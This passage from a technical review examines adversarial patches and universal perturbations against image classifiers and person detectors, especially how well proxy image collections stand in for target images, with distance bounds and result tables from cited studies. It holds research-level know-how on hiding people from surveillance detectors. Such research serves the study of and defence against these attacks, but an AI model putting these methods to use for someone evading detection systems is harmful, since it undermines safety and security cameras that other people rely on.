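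The larger gap for Places365 comes from a few classes. For "fig" on VGG19, the targeted ratio was 74.4% with ImageNet and only 24.3% with Places365. Without that class, the gap on VGG19 would shrink from 7.1 points to about 1. The Places365 perturbation for "fig" still changed the label of 94.3% of the pictures, but mostly to something other than "fig". A proxy can evidently be good enough for an untargeted attack but poor for a particular target, and an average over eight classes hides this.

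Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on four networks trained on CIFAR100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR10. On one network, the proxies did two to three points worse than CIFAR100 itself, but on the other three they all did slightly better.

According to the paper, proxy images need not contain any object from the classifier's classes. The experiments don't quite test this, because nobody removed the dogs, cars and chairs that ImageNet shares with COCO and VOC. All three proxies also consist of everyday photographs, so the table is strong evidence that one large collection of photographs can replace another, but it is not evidence about X-rays or drawings.

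### Blank pictures, noise and missing labels

If images act like noise, real noise should make a good proxy, but it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues made "sea lion" perturbations for VGG19 on plain white images and on random Gaussian noise:

| Background | Targeted fooling ratio | Untargeted fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 72.3% | 92.7% |
| White images | 0.1% | 37.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 33.5% |

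The white and noise backgrounds failed for different reasons. VGG19 classified the white-background perturbation as "sea lion" when it was shown by itself. The optimisation had found features of the right class, but with no other image content to overcome, they were too weak to determine the label once added to a photograph. The noise-background perturbation never developed the right features. VGG19 classified it by itself as "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes. So a proxy image has to contain the kind of structure found in the target images, even if it shows different objects.

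The number of pictures matters too. With ten ImageNet pictures, a perturbation for VGG16 reached a targeted ratio of 66.0%, but with ten from Places365 it reached 0.7%. With 100 pictures the figures were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 both were about 82%. Perhaps ten ImageNet pictures contain enough of what the perturbation must withstand, while ten pictures of scenes do not. There is only one result for each size, though, so a different ten might have done better.

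The other limit concerned untargeted attacks, for which Zhang and colleagues used a loss that lowered the logit of the true class until another class overtook it. Losses based on the true class need labelled pictures, so Zhang and colleagues wrote that the proxy had to be the original training dataset.

A year later, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for labels. The attack minimises a new loss, the cosine similarity between the logit vectors of the clean and perturbed images, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. On VGG16, it reached an untargeted ratio of 97.4%, against 94.3% for the older loss with labels.

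Both of these perturbations were made with ImageNet pictures, so the comparison shows only that the labels were unnecessary. Unsuitable backgrounds still reduced performance with the new loss. Averaged over five networks, the untargeted ratio was 94.2% with ImageNet pictures, 67.9% with Gaussian noise and 62.1% with flat images. Artificial images with more varied patterns gave results closer to those of real images.

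### What the pictures still influence

The same follow-up contains evidence that the images are not pure noise. Zhang and colleagues optimised untargeted perturbations on pictures from a single ImageNet class, "quilt", and tested them on all classes. On VGG16, the fooling ratio was 97.4% for perturbations made on all classes and 91.8% for those made on "quilt" alone. On ResNet152, the drop was larger, from 90.2% to 77.6%.

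An untargeted perturbation usually drives most images to the same wrong label, and that label depended on the class of the proxy images. It was "candle" for quilts and "brain coral" for plates of carbonara, and repeated runs on the same class mostly led to the same label. The content of the proxy images therefore influences which features the optimisation finds. An attacker who wants any wrong label can ignore this, but one who wants a specific label has to include it in the loss.

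Some images also resist perturbation more than others. Two perturbations made for VGG16 in separate runs failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 test images, and 1,028 images resisted both. If the failures were random, the overlap would be about 34. The resistant images tended to have strong edges or repeating patterns.

In one example from the 2020 paper, VGG19 still classified a photograph of a pineapple correctly, with 99.9% confidence, despite an added perturbation targeted at "sea lion". The logits for the combined image correlated at 0.85 with those for the photograph and at 0.28 with those for the perturbation. The pineapple also dominated when the researchers added its photograph to one of a jeep.

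The perturbation therefore dominates when its features are stronger than the picture's. This is consistent with the failure of white backgrounds, which have no features for the perturbation to overcome. It also suggests that pictures with strong features would make good proxies, because the optimisation would have to find a stronger pattern, although neither paper tested this.

### From faint perturbations to patches

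All of this concerns patterns spread over the whole image. A patch might dominate the classifier's output even more easily because its pixels are unrestricted, and Brown and colleagues wrote that even small patches make a classifier ignore the other items in a scene. But a patch covering 5% of an image leaves the rest untouched, often including the whole main object. The patch then has to outweigh the object's features from elsewhere in the picture, whereas a perturbation spread over every pixel can corrupt them directly.

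In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) cut random squares of 80 × 80 pixels out of faint universal perturbations and tested each square alone. In the most effective squares, a person could make out features of the target class, such as the head of a bird. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while image-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. A patch needs both properties because it has to work from a small area and in different positions.

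Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, examined patches directly and started from Zhang and colleagues' idea. They studied convolutional networks, which turn an image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing mainly one region. Many such classifiers then average the vectors over the grid, a step called global average pooling, and compute the logit of class y from the average:

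logit_y = (1 / hw) Σ_{i,j} f_{i,j} · w_y + b_y

Here h and w are the height and width of the grid, f_{i,j} is the feature vector at position (i, j), w_y is the weight vector for class y, and b_y is a constant. A patch mainly affects the vectors near its position, so it has to make those few vectors very long to change the average.

Suppose the patch controls 16 of the grid's 49 positions, and each of the other 33 supplies one unit of evidence for the true class. The 16 positions must then supply more than two units each for the wrong class. Yu and colleagues did this kind of calculation more carefully for ResNet-50, using the measured area of the image that influences each vector. They estimated that the largest change caused by the patch must be at least 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors. When they placed a patch covering 5% of the image at random positions, the change was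 at least that large for 99.2% of the test images. The patch's relative influence on the features also grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early block of layers to 3.39 in the last.

The researchers then added layers that shorten any unusually long feature vector. Patches had reduced the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3%. With the added layers, accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 73.3%, but patches reduced it only to 59.6%, even though the researchers designed new ones against the modified network. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because limiting the long vectors removed most of the patches' effect.

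*PatchGuard* (2020) relies on the same mechanism. It uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can affect only a few features and has to give them abnormally high values to succeed. The defence looks for these values and masks them. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) likewise starts from the hypothesis that patches introduce spurious, highly influential features.

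In classifiers with average pooling, the patch has to outweigh the total evidence in the rest of the picture. The strength of that evidence may be similar in any collection of ordinary photographs, whatever they show, which is a plausible reason why the proxy matters so little. This is an inference from Yu and colleagues' results, because they did not vary the images used to make the patch.

Detectors are a harder case because they predict boxes at many positions instead of averaging the whole image into one vector. A patch in the corner therefore cannot succeed just by producing long feature vectors. It has to disturb features at the object's position. Doing so may depend more on how scenes are laid out, which could be one reason the carpet-bombing patch lost 30% to 39% of its effect on YOLOv2 when it was designed on proxy images.

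*AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, offers some evidence on this. Its patch lowered the average confidence that a person was present from 84.3% to 39.4%, but the confidence stayed above the detection threshold in 133 of 525 images. The paper also maps the detector's features for people with and without the patch, and reports that the patch shifts them in a consistent direction. The maps are weak evidence of a common direction because they use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while preserving mainly which points are close neighbours. In some kinds of scene the features hardly moved, which is more informative because it means that the background still affected the outcome.

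Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) shows maps of a face recogniser's last feature layer in which the patch accounts for nearly all the activity. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) identifies an internal feature of the robot-control model π0.5 that tracks the presence of a patch. Suppressing this feature improved the robot's success rate more than suppressing randomly chosen ones. But when the patch stayed in view for the whole task, suppression lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. Either the patch acts through other features too, or continuous suppression itself reduces performance.

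### Rival explanations

In a widely cited 2019 theory, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Under this theory, an attack exploits something that the network correctly learned from its training data but that people don't notice.

Park and colleagues tested how much universal perturbations rely on non-robust features. For each training picture, they chose one of ten classes at random, added a perturbation targeted at that class, and relabelled the picture as that class, so that only the perturbation connected the picture to its label. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones. The network reached 74.5% accuracy when trained with image-specific perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for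 guessing. Universal perturbations therefore use non-robust features, but much less than image-specific ones do.

Accuracy fell sharply as each perturbation had to work on more pictures, from 74.5% for one picture to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Recognisable shapes became clear only from about 64 pictures upwards. This fits well with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a more varied background makes the optimisation lose subtle signals specific to one picture and keep features that survive on all of them. The variety of the pictures mattered less. Perturbations made on a single class gave 23.9% accuracy, and those made on a single subclass, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1%.

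Geometric explanations start from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where a classifier switches from one label to another. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that the directions leading across the boundary are similar for many images and lie in a small shared subspace, so a single perturbation along one of them can push most images across. The same group later attributed this to the boundary's curvature. If so, a proxy should work to the extent that the boundary has the same shape around the proxy images as around the target images.

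Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also suggested that the wrong labels favoured by universal perturbations occupy large regions of image space. Zhang and colleagues dispute this in their 2021 follow-up. Their perturbation made VGG16 label 90.1% of all test images "brain coral", but random noise produced that label for only 50 of 50,000, even though it changed 42.7% of the predictions. Random noise explores only the neighbourhood of each picture, so this test can't rule out a large region further away. Training the perturbation on different pictures changed the favoured label from "brain coral" to "candle", which is a better objection because the network's regions stayed the same.

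The geometric and feature accounts may partly describe the same thing. In 2018, Saumya Jetley and colleagues found that directions of strong boundary curvature behave like features of particular classes, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with their own findings. But Zhang and colleagues question whether an attack needs to use the boundary at all. They cite results for the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which computes the shortest way across the boundary for one picture after another and adds up the steps. With a proxy dataset, that algorithm's untargeted fooling ratio fell from 93.3% to 73.1% on AlexNet and from 78.9% to 28.2% on GoogleNet. Zhang and colleagues' own attack lost nothing on AlexNet and 0.9 points on GoogleNet when they replaced ImageNet with COCO.

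These results show that the size of the data gap depends on the algorithm as well as the images. An attack that follows the boundary around each proxy image fits details that may not hold elsewhere, while one that strengthens a feature against varied backgrounds depends much less on where those backgrounds came from. Curvature may still matter, because a perturbation found without following the boundary may still point in a direction where the boundary curves.

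## What "similar" means and how it can be measured

An attacker can measure how often a finished patch works on proxy images, but needs to know how often it will work on target images. The distance between the two collections of images limits how much these success rates can differ. For real photographs this limit is almost useless, because the distance includes every difference between the collections, even the many that don't affect how well the patch works.

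### A guarantee for a fixed patch

Fix the patch and the model, and let A be the set of all images on which the patch succeeds. If P is the distribution of target images and Q the distribution of proxy images, the success rates are P(A) and Q(A). The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images B:

TV(P, Q) = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)|

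It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Since A is one of the sets B, the difference for A cannot exceed the largest one:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If a patch succeeds on 90% of proxy images and the distance is 0.3, it must succeed on at least 60% of target images. Success can fall to this minimum if, for example, a patch always works by day and never at night, and night scenes make up 10% of the proxy images and 40% of the target images. If the collections match in every other way, their distance is 0.3 and success falls from 90% to 60%. The 90% must be measured on proxy images that weren't used to make the patch, because it may do better on those that were.

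The argument is a simple case of a learning-theory result that *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) derives for a classifier trained on one source of data and used on another. The general result has an extra term because the correct labels may follow different rules in the two sources. A patch attack doesn't need that term, since its success on an image depends only on the image, the patch and the model. Some authors define the distance as twice the one used here, so a distance of 0.3 here is 0.6 under their definition.

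The data gap compares two patches, one made on each collection, so its bound is twice as large. The best patch for the target images loses at most TV(P, Q) when moved to the proxy images, where it does no better than the best patch for the proxy. The proxy patch loses at most another TV(P, Q) when moved to the target images, so the data gap is at most 2 · TV(P, Q). This assumes that the optimisation finds the best patch for the proxy. At a distance of 0.3, the gap could be as large as 60 points.

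Total variation treats two nearly identical photographs as entirely different. The Wasserstein distance W₁ takes account of how far apart they are. Imagine pairing the images of one collection with those of the other and averaging the distance between partners. W₁ is the average for the cheapest pairing. To use it, replace yes-or-no success with a score g(x) that changes gradually, such as the probability of the attacker's chosen label once the patch is in image x. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance between images, it is Lipschitz with constant L. The scores of two partners then differ by at most L times their distance, and averaging over the cheapest pairing gives

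|E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q)

With L = 0.02 and W₁ = 5, the average probability of the chosen label can differ by at most 0.1.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, treat both distances as members of one family:

γ_F(P, Q) = sup_{f∈F} |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is twice the total variation distance. If F consists of all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the result is W₁. The guarantee holds for any attack whose score belongs to F, and a smaller F gives a smaller distance.

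The Lipschitz version isn't much help either when distance is measured in pixels. Faint universal perturbations change most labels, so the outputs of ordinary networks can change sharply over short distances, which makes L large.

### Why the bound is nearly empty for photographs

Total variation (TV) also measures how well anyone could guess which collection an image came from. If both collections are equally likely, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. So if a classifier guesses the collection with accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1.

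Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to classify images by the dataset they came from. They took a million images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (images from a web crawl). A network classified 84.7% of new images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With ImageNet in place of DataComp, the accuracy was 92.7%.

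For three sources, an accuracy of *a* implies an average pairwise distance of at least (3*a* − 1)/2, which is 0.77 for the first trio and 0.89 for the second. At those average distances, a patch that succeeds on 90% of proxy images would have a guaranteed success rate on target images of at most 13% for the first trio and 1% for the second. The bound is correct but far too pessimistic. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with universal perturbations, replacing ImageNet with COCO lowered targeted success by only one point.

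One reason is that collections differ in ways that may be irrelevant to a patch. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that networks recognise a collection largely from traces of resizing. The typical size of the original pictures differs between collections, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint patterns. A trained network assigned 808 of 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. The researchers also trained a network only on the difference between each picture and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. It identified the source 88.46% of the time, compared with 84.21% for the pictures themselves.

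They then grouped the pictures by content, using features from the vision model DINOv2 and no information about their sources. The groups matched the sources for 46.95% of pictures, not far above the 33.33% expected by chance. Clustering finds only the largest differences, so this result doesn't show that the contents are almost the same. A simple linear classifier trained on the same features identified the source of 66.91% of pictures.

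### Counting only the differences that matter

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, identified two problems with total variation. It cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it is too strict, because it covers every possible set of images. Their alternative covers only the sets that classifiers of a chosen type H can pick out:

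d_H(P, Q) = 2 sup_{h∈H} |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|

Here h is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1. This distance is at most twice the total variation, and you can estimate it by training a classifier from H to separate the two collections. If H is simple enough, the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow.

The untargeted fooling ratio fits this theory well because it is the rate at which two functions of the same image disagree, namely the model's label with the patch and its label without it. For classifiers with two labels, Ben-David and colleagues prove that such a disagreement rate can differ between two image collections by at most half of a distance of this kind, computed from the sets of images on which pairs of classifiers disagree.

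The same idea yields a definition of similarity for patch attacks. Let D be the set of patches the attacker could make, and let A_δ be the set of images on which patch δ succeeds. The relevant distance is

d_D(P, Q) = sup_{δ∈D} |P(A_δ) − Q(A_δ)|

Two collections are similar in this sense if no patch in D works much more often on one than on the other. They can differ in compression or subject and still be similar if the differences rarely change whether a patch works. The definition depends on the target model and the size of the patch, so a proxy may be similar enough for one attack but not for another. This similarity is hard to compute because it involves every possible patch and requires target images.

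### Strong patches tolerate poor proxies

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the strength of the patch changes the result. Suppose that every clean image has a margin m, the amount by which the evidence for the model's current label exceeds the evidence for the attacker's label. The patch shifts the evidence towards the attacker's label by Δ, and succeeds when Δ > m. If margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

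success rate = Φ((Δ − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Let σ be 2 in both collections, with a mean margin of 5 for the proxy images and 7 for the target images.

| Push Δ | Success on proxy images | Success on target images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 24.2 points |
| 6 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 points |
| 8 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24.2 points |
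| 12 | 99.98% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The images are the same in every row, but the loss ranges from 0.6 to 38.3 points. The total variation distance between the two margin distributions is 0.383, so the guarantee is exact for a patch of medium strength and very loose for a strong one. This would explain why all three proxies worked almost perfectly in Labarbarie and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, while the same swap of images made a visible difference on YOLOv2.

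The model treats Δ as given, but Δ also depends on the proxy, because the attacker optimises the patch on the proxy images. Images on which the attack succeeds easily may produce a weak push, as white images did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### The parts of similarity

The similarity of proxy images to target images depends on the background and texture, the object classes, the objects' size and pose, the patch's scale and position, and the camera and its resolution. Collections of photographs can differ in all of these at once.

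In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) separated some of the differences between YFCC, CC and DataComp. They removed most of the information from every picture, then trained a new network to identify which dataset each picture came from using what was left. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

| What was left of each picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
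| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| A class label for each pixel | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These collections differ in what their images show as well as in how the images were resized. The caption result is good evidence of this, since a caption preserves no traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right, though, that such traces are enough to identify a source.

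The table shows how much the collections differ in each part, but not how much each difference makes a patch less effective. The experiments with classifiers suggest that texture matters more than object classes. Attacks on detectors probably also depend on the size and arrangement of objects.

Camera distance changes the size of the object, the size of the patch and the amount of visible detail all at once. *DOEPatch* (2023) tested printed patches with a camera 2 to 10 metres away. Success fell at medium distances, which the paper attributes to the patches looking smaller and more blurred. Its best patch for YOLOv2 succeeded 70% of the time from the front at two metres, and less often from other angles.

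The attacker has more control over the patch's scale, position and rotation than over the other parts, because EoT can simulate them without new photographs. *Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, describes an attack that scaled the patch to between 25% and 125% of its original size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, and changed its contrast by up to 20%. But the attacker still has to guess which transformations will occur.

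### When the patch appears differently than expected

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of a wrong guess about the transformations. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with full access to the model. For each setting, they made one patch for each of 100 randomly chosen target classes. They restricted the transformations during optimisation, then tested the patches on 512 ImageNet images under the full range of transformations. All the photographs came from the same collection, so the experiment isolated the effect of the transformations.

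Scale mattered most. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side was shorter than 30% of the image's edge (9% of the area for a square patch). Patches optimised at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did at large ones. Fendley and colleagues suggest that a large patch relies less on individual pixels, so its pattern survives shrinking.

Part of this drop isn't caused by a mismatch, because a small patch has less influence even when the attacker expects its size. The 30% figure also isn't a general threshold. Yu and colleagues' patches defeated a ResNet-50 almost completely, and some covered only 5% of the image. However, Yu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Fendley and colleagues counted only the label the attacker had chosen.

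Patches optimised over a wide range of rotation angles did better on average, but worse at their best angle, than patches optimised over a narrow range. In a separate study of face recognition, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) found that small errors in position did limited damage. After a shift of five pixels, patches still succeeded in 79.24% of cases on one model and 53.11% on another.

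For position, Fendley and colleagues used saliency, a measure of how strongly each part of an image affects the model's output for the image's true class. They optimised and tested patches at the most salient place, the least salient place and random places. The following are average success rates for 15 target classes of middling difficulty:

| Optimised at | Tested at most salient place | Tested at random places | Tested at least salient place |
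|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient place | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random places | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient place | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches made for random positions worked reasonably well everywhere. Those made for the least salient position worked better there but lost 23 points at random positions, perhaps because they had adapted to a narrow set of positions. An attacker who doesn't know where the patch will appear therefore loses little by optimising over random positions. For attackers who can choose the position, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* describes later methods that optimise it together with the pattern.

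These results also fit the margin model. Among patches optimised at random places, the strongest lost the least when moved from the most salient place to a random one. The drop was 1.2 points for the 15 easiest target classes, 5.6 for the middle 15 and 7.8 for the hardest 15.

### Two common distances between collections

Researchers who compare image collections usually convert each picture into a list of features with a trained network and then compare the features. The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for judging generated images. It uses 2,048 features from Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For collections with mean feature vectors μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q,

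FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2})^{1/2})

The first term measures the difference between the averages. The second measures the difference in how the features vary, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², so the two margin distributions above, with means of 5 and 7 and equal spreads, would be at a distance of 4. FID is the square of a Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions fitted to the features, so it ignores anything that their means and covariances do not capture.

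A single number also doesn't show what the difference consists of. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the FID between COCO photographs and pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. The largest contribution, 24.0% of the total, came from a direction that ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The next largest was 3.8%. If clutter also dominates the FID between a proxy and a target collection, the FID could be relevant to an attack on a detector but misleading for an attack on a classifier.

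Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) belongs to the same family as total variation and W₁. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it with a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two items are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from one collection, and y and y′ from the other. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the first collection, 0.5 within the second and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect differences that FID misses. But neither measure can detect differences that the features don't capture.

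The choice of features can therefore matter more than the formula. *TRIG* (2026), which concerns texture in generated images, reviews findings that resizing and compression alter FID. It also describes CMMD, which applies MMD to features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. *M3-Score* (2026) objects that CLIP was trained on natural images and lacks the knowledge needed to judge anatomy in medical scans. The same objection applies to using CLIP features to compare a proxy set of everyday photographs with a hospital's X-rays.

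A small FID or MMD computed on another network's features does not guarantee that a patch will succeed, because two images may have similar Inception features but very different margins in the target model. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether either distance predicts a patch's success.

### No curve of success against distance

No published study appears to plot patch success against FID, MMD or any other distance between the proxy and target images. Most experiments compare only two to four proxies, and with so few, many distance measures would appear to predict success. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), for instance, concludes from two proxies that the choice does not affect how well its universal perturbations transfer. Average success was 69.2% with ImageNet and 65.4% with COCO, but COCO did worse on all eight classification datasets, so the choice seems to have a small effect.

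The closest thing to such a plot concerns distances between models. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) passed the same images through two networks and measured how much the resulting features overlapped. They then made image-specific perturbations on one network and tried them on the other. Overlap had a positive correlation of 0.56 with attack success. If the relationship is linear, overlap accounts for about 31% of the variation in success. This result applies to the model gap, because the networks differed and the attacker's images did not come from a proxy.

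A useful test for patches would hold the model and patch size fixed, use patches of medium strength, and compare more than one distance across many proxies, with several patches per proxy. One candidate for the comparison is average patch saliency (APS), a score for ranking proxy datasets before anyone makes a patch.

Even a reliable curve would be of limited use to an attacker, because measuring FID or MMD requires target images. FID's covariance matrix for 2,048 features cannot have full rank with fewer than 2,049 of them. With only 100 target images, an attacker can instead try the patch on them and measure a 90% success rate to within about six points.

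## How much is lost between real datasets

Without a curve of patch success against the distance between datasets, estimates of the data gap have to come from individual experiments that swap one public dataset for another. Most published swaps test patches that hide people from object detectors. Many of them don't measure the data gap, because the researchers optimised a single patch on dataset A, tested it on A and then on B, and counted the drop in success as the loss, with no patch optimised on B for comparison.

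Let S(A→B) be the success rate on B of a patch made on A, with the model held fixed. The drop then has two parts:

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(B→B) − S(A→B)] + [S(A→A) − S(B→B)]

The first bracket is the data gap, and computing it requires a second patch, made on B. The second bracket compares two patches, each tested on the dataset it was made on, so it measures how much harder B is to attack than A. Suppose a patch made on A succeeds on 80% of A and 65% of B, while a patch made on B succeeds on 70% of B. Of the 15-point drop, 5 points are the data gap and 10 are because B is harder to attack.

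### INRIA and MPII in every combination

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, did make the second patch. They attacked YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector trained on COCO, using INRIA Person and MPII Human Pose, a collection of photographs for research on body posture. They wanted patches that someone could wear on a T-shirt, so the patches had to look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog. To keep them natural, they adjusted the patches through the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of changing the pixels directly. In each round, they pasted the patch over the people the detector had found and adjusted it to lower the detector's confidence.

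They also tested an earlier method by Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues, which uses an older type of image generator. The table gives the detector's mAP with each patch, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Without a patch the score is 100, because the researchers used the detector's output on clean images as the ground truth.

| Patch made on | Lin's method, tested on INRIA | Lin's method, tested on MPII | Hu's method, tested on INRIA | Hu's method, tested on MPII |
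|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 8.45 | 2.38 | 8.67 | 0.51 |
| MPII | 15.59 | 6.10 | 22.05 | 7.92 |
| Both | 12.38 | 4.04 | 18.45 | 6.32 |

When INRIA was the target, patches made only on MPII did worse than patches made on INRIA, by 7.1 points with Lin's method and 13.4 with Hu's. When MPII was the target, the INRIA patches still did better, by 3.7 and 7.4 points. Adding MPII pictures to INRIA made the training data more varied but the patches worse on both test sets.

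Lin and colleagues' MPII patch reduces mAP to 6.10 on MPII but only to 15.59 on INRIA, so the attack is 9.5 points weaker on INRIA. By the formula above, 7.1 of those points are the data gap and 2.4 come from INRIA being harder to attack, so a comparison using only this patch would overstate the gap by a third.

An unoptimised generated picture already lowered the mAP on INRIA to 63.84. Optimisation lowered it by a further 55.4 points with INRIA as the source and 48.3 with MPII, so the MPII proxy kept 87% of the effect that depends on data. Each score seems to come from a single patch, but for each target, the same source was better with both methods.

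### Why pictures of pedestrians make a good proxy

Surprisingly, INRIA was the better source for attacking MPII. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a printed patch that hides people from YOLOv2. They wrote that footage of the target scene would presumably give a better patch than a generic dataset, but they had none. They chose INRIA, though they acknowledged that COCO and PASCAL VOC were more challenging.

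Thys and colleagues chose INRIA over COCO and VOC because of where the patch would land. A program can work out exactly where a sticker will go on a stop sign, because stop signs all have the same shape, but a person has no such fixed spot. The researchers instead ran the detector on each picture and pasted the patch at a fixed position relative to the box it drew around each person. This works well when the box contains a standing figure, as it usually does in INRIA. In COCO and VOC, even a lone hand may be labelled "person", and the same rule then puts the patch on the hand, so the optimisation has to find one pattern that works on chests, hands and half-hidden faces.

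The INRIA pictures show full-length pedestrians, which is also what a surveillance camera was expected to see. On the INRIA test pictures, YOLOv2 still found 87.14% of the people when they carried a patch of random noise, but only 26.46% when they carried the best optimised patch. In the failures, the patch was not centred on the person, and the position of the printed version seemed to matter too.

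An attacker may do better with pictures that share the target's layout than with pictures of similar scenery. This is a reasonable inference from how the attack works, but Thys and colleagues did not make a COCO patch for comparison.

Similar layout can't explain the result for MPII, since MPII pictures must resemble other MPII pictures more closely than INRIA pictures do. INRIA's regular layout may help whatever the target looks like. The attack may also have been harder on INRIA, since every patch in the table left a higher mAP there than on MPII, and optimising on harder images may produce a stronger pattern. Zhang and colleagues' white images, which presented no such difficulty, had the opposite effect. Picture quality could matter as well. Lin and colleagues themselves mention only possible differences in the position, number and viewing angle of the people.

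Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, found something similar when they changed the object instead of the dataset. They made one patch to hide people, one to hide horses and one to hide buses, and tested them on all 20 classes of VOC. These are the average precisions for three of the classes:

| Patch | People | Horses | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
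| Plain gray | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Made to hide people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Made to hide horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 |
| Made to hide buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

The patch made from pictures of people hid horses much better than the patch made from pictures of horses, which did worse than a plain gray patch. So the pictures closest to the target were not the best ones for making the patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the "person" patch transfers so well because people appear alongside most other objects. Another possible reason is that COCO, the dataset they used to make the patches, has far more pictures of people than of horses.

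### From INRIA to COCO

The most common test is to train a patch on INRIA's pedestrian images and try it on COCO's busier scenes. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024; first titled *DiffPatch*) used INRIA's 614 training images to make natural-looking patches, which were pasted onto people's clothing. It tested the patches on INRIA's 288 test images, 569 images from MPII, 729 from COCO and 1,000 high-resolution images from the internet. The paper names the detector as YOLOv4, but the INRIA success rates are identical to those it reports elsewhere for YOLOv4-tiny, so it almost certainly used the smaller model.

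They ran the same test on patches made with Lin's and Hu's methods and with T-SEA, a 2023 attack designed to transfer between detectors. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the detector's average precision. A stronger attack raises ASR and lowers average precision.

| Tested on | Wang | T-SEA | Hu | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 79.1 / 9.2 | 56.8 / 12.2 | 78.9 / 13.7 | 75.0 / 15.6 |
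| MPII | 75.9 / 12.5 | 60.3 / 17.0 | 73.4 / 17.3 | 73.3 / 17.9 |
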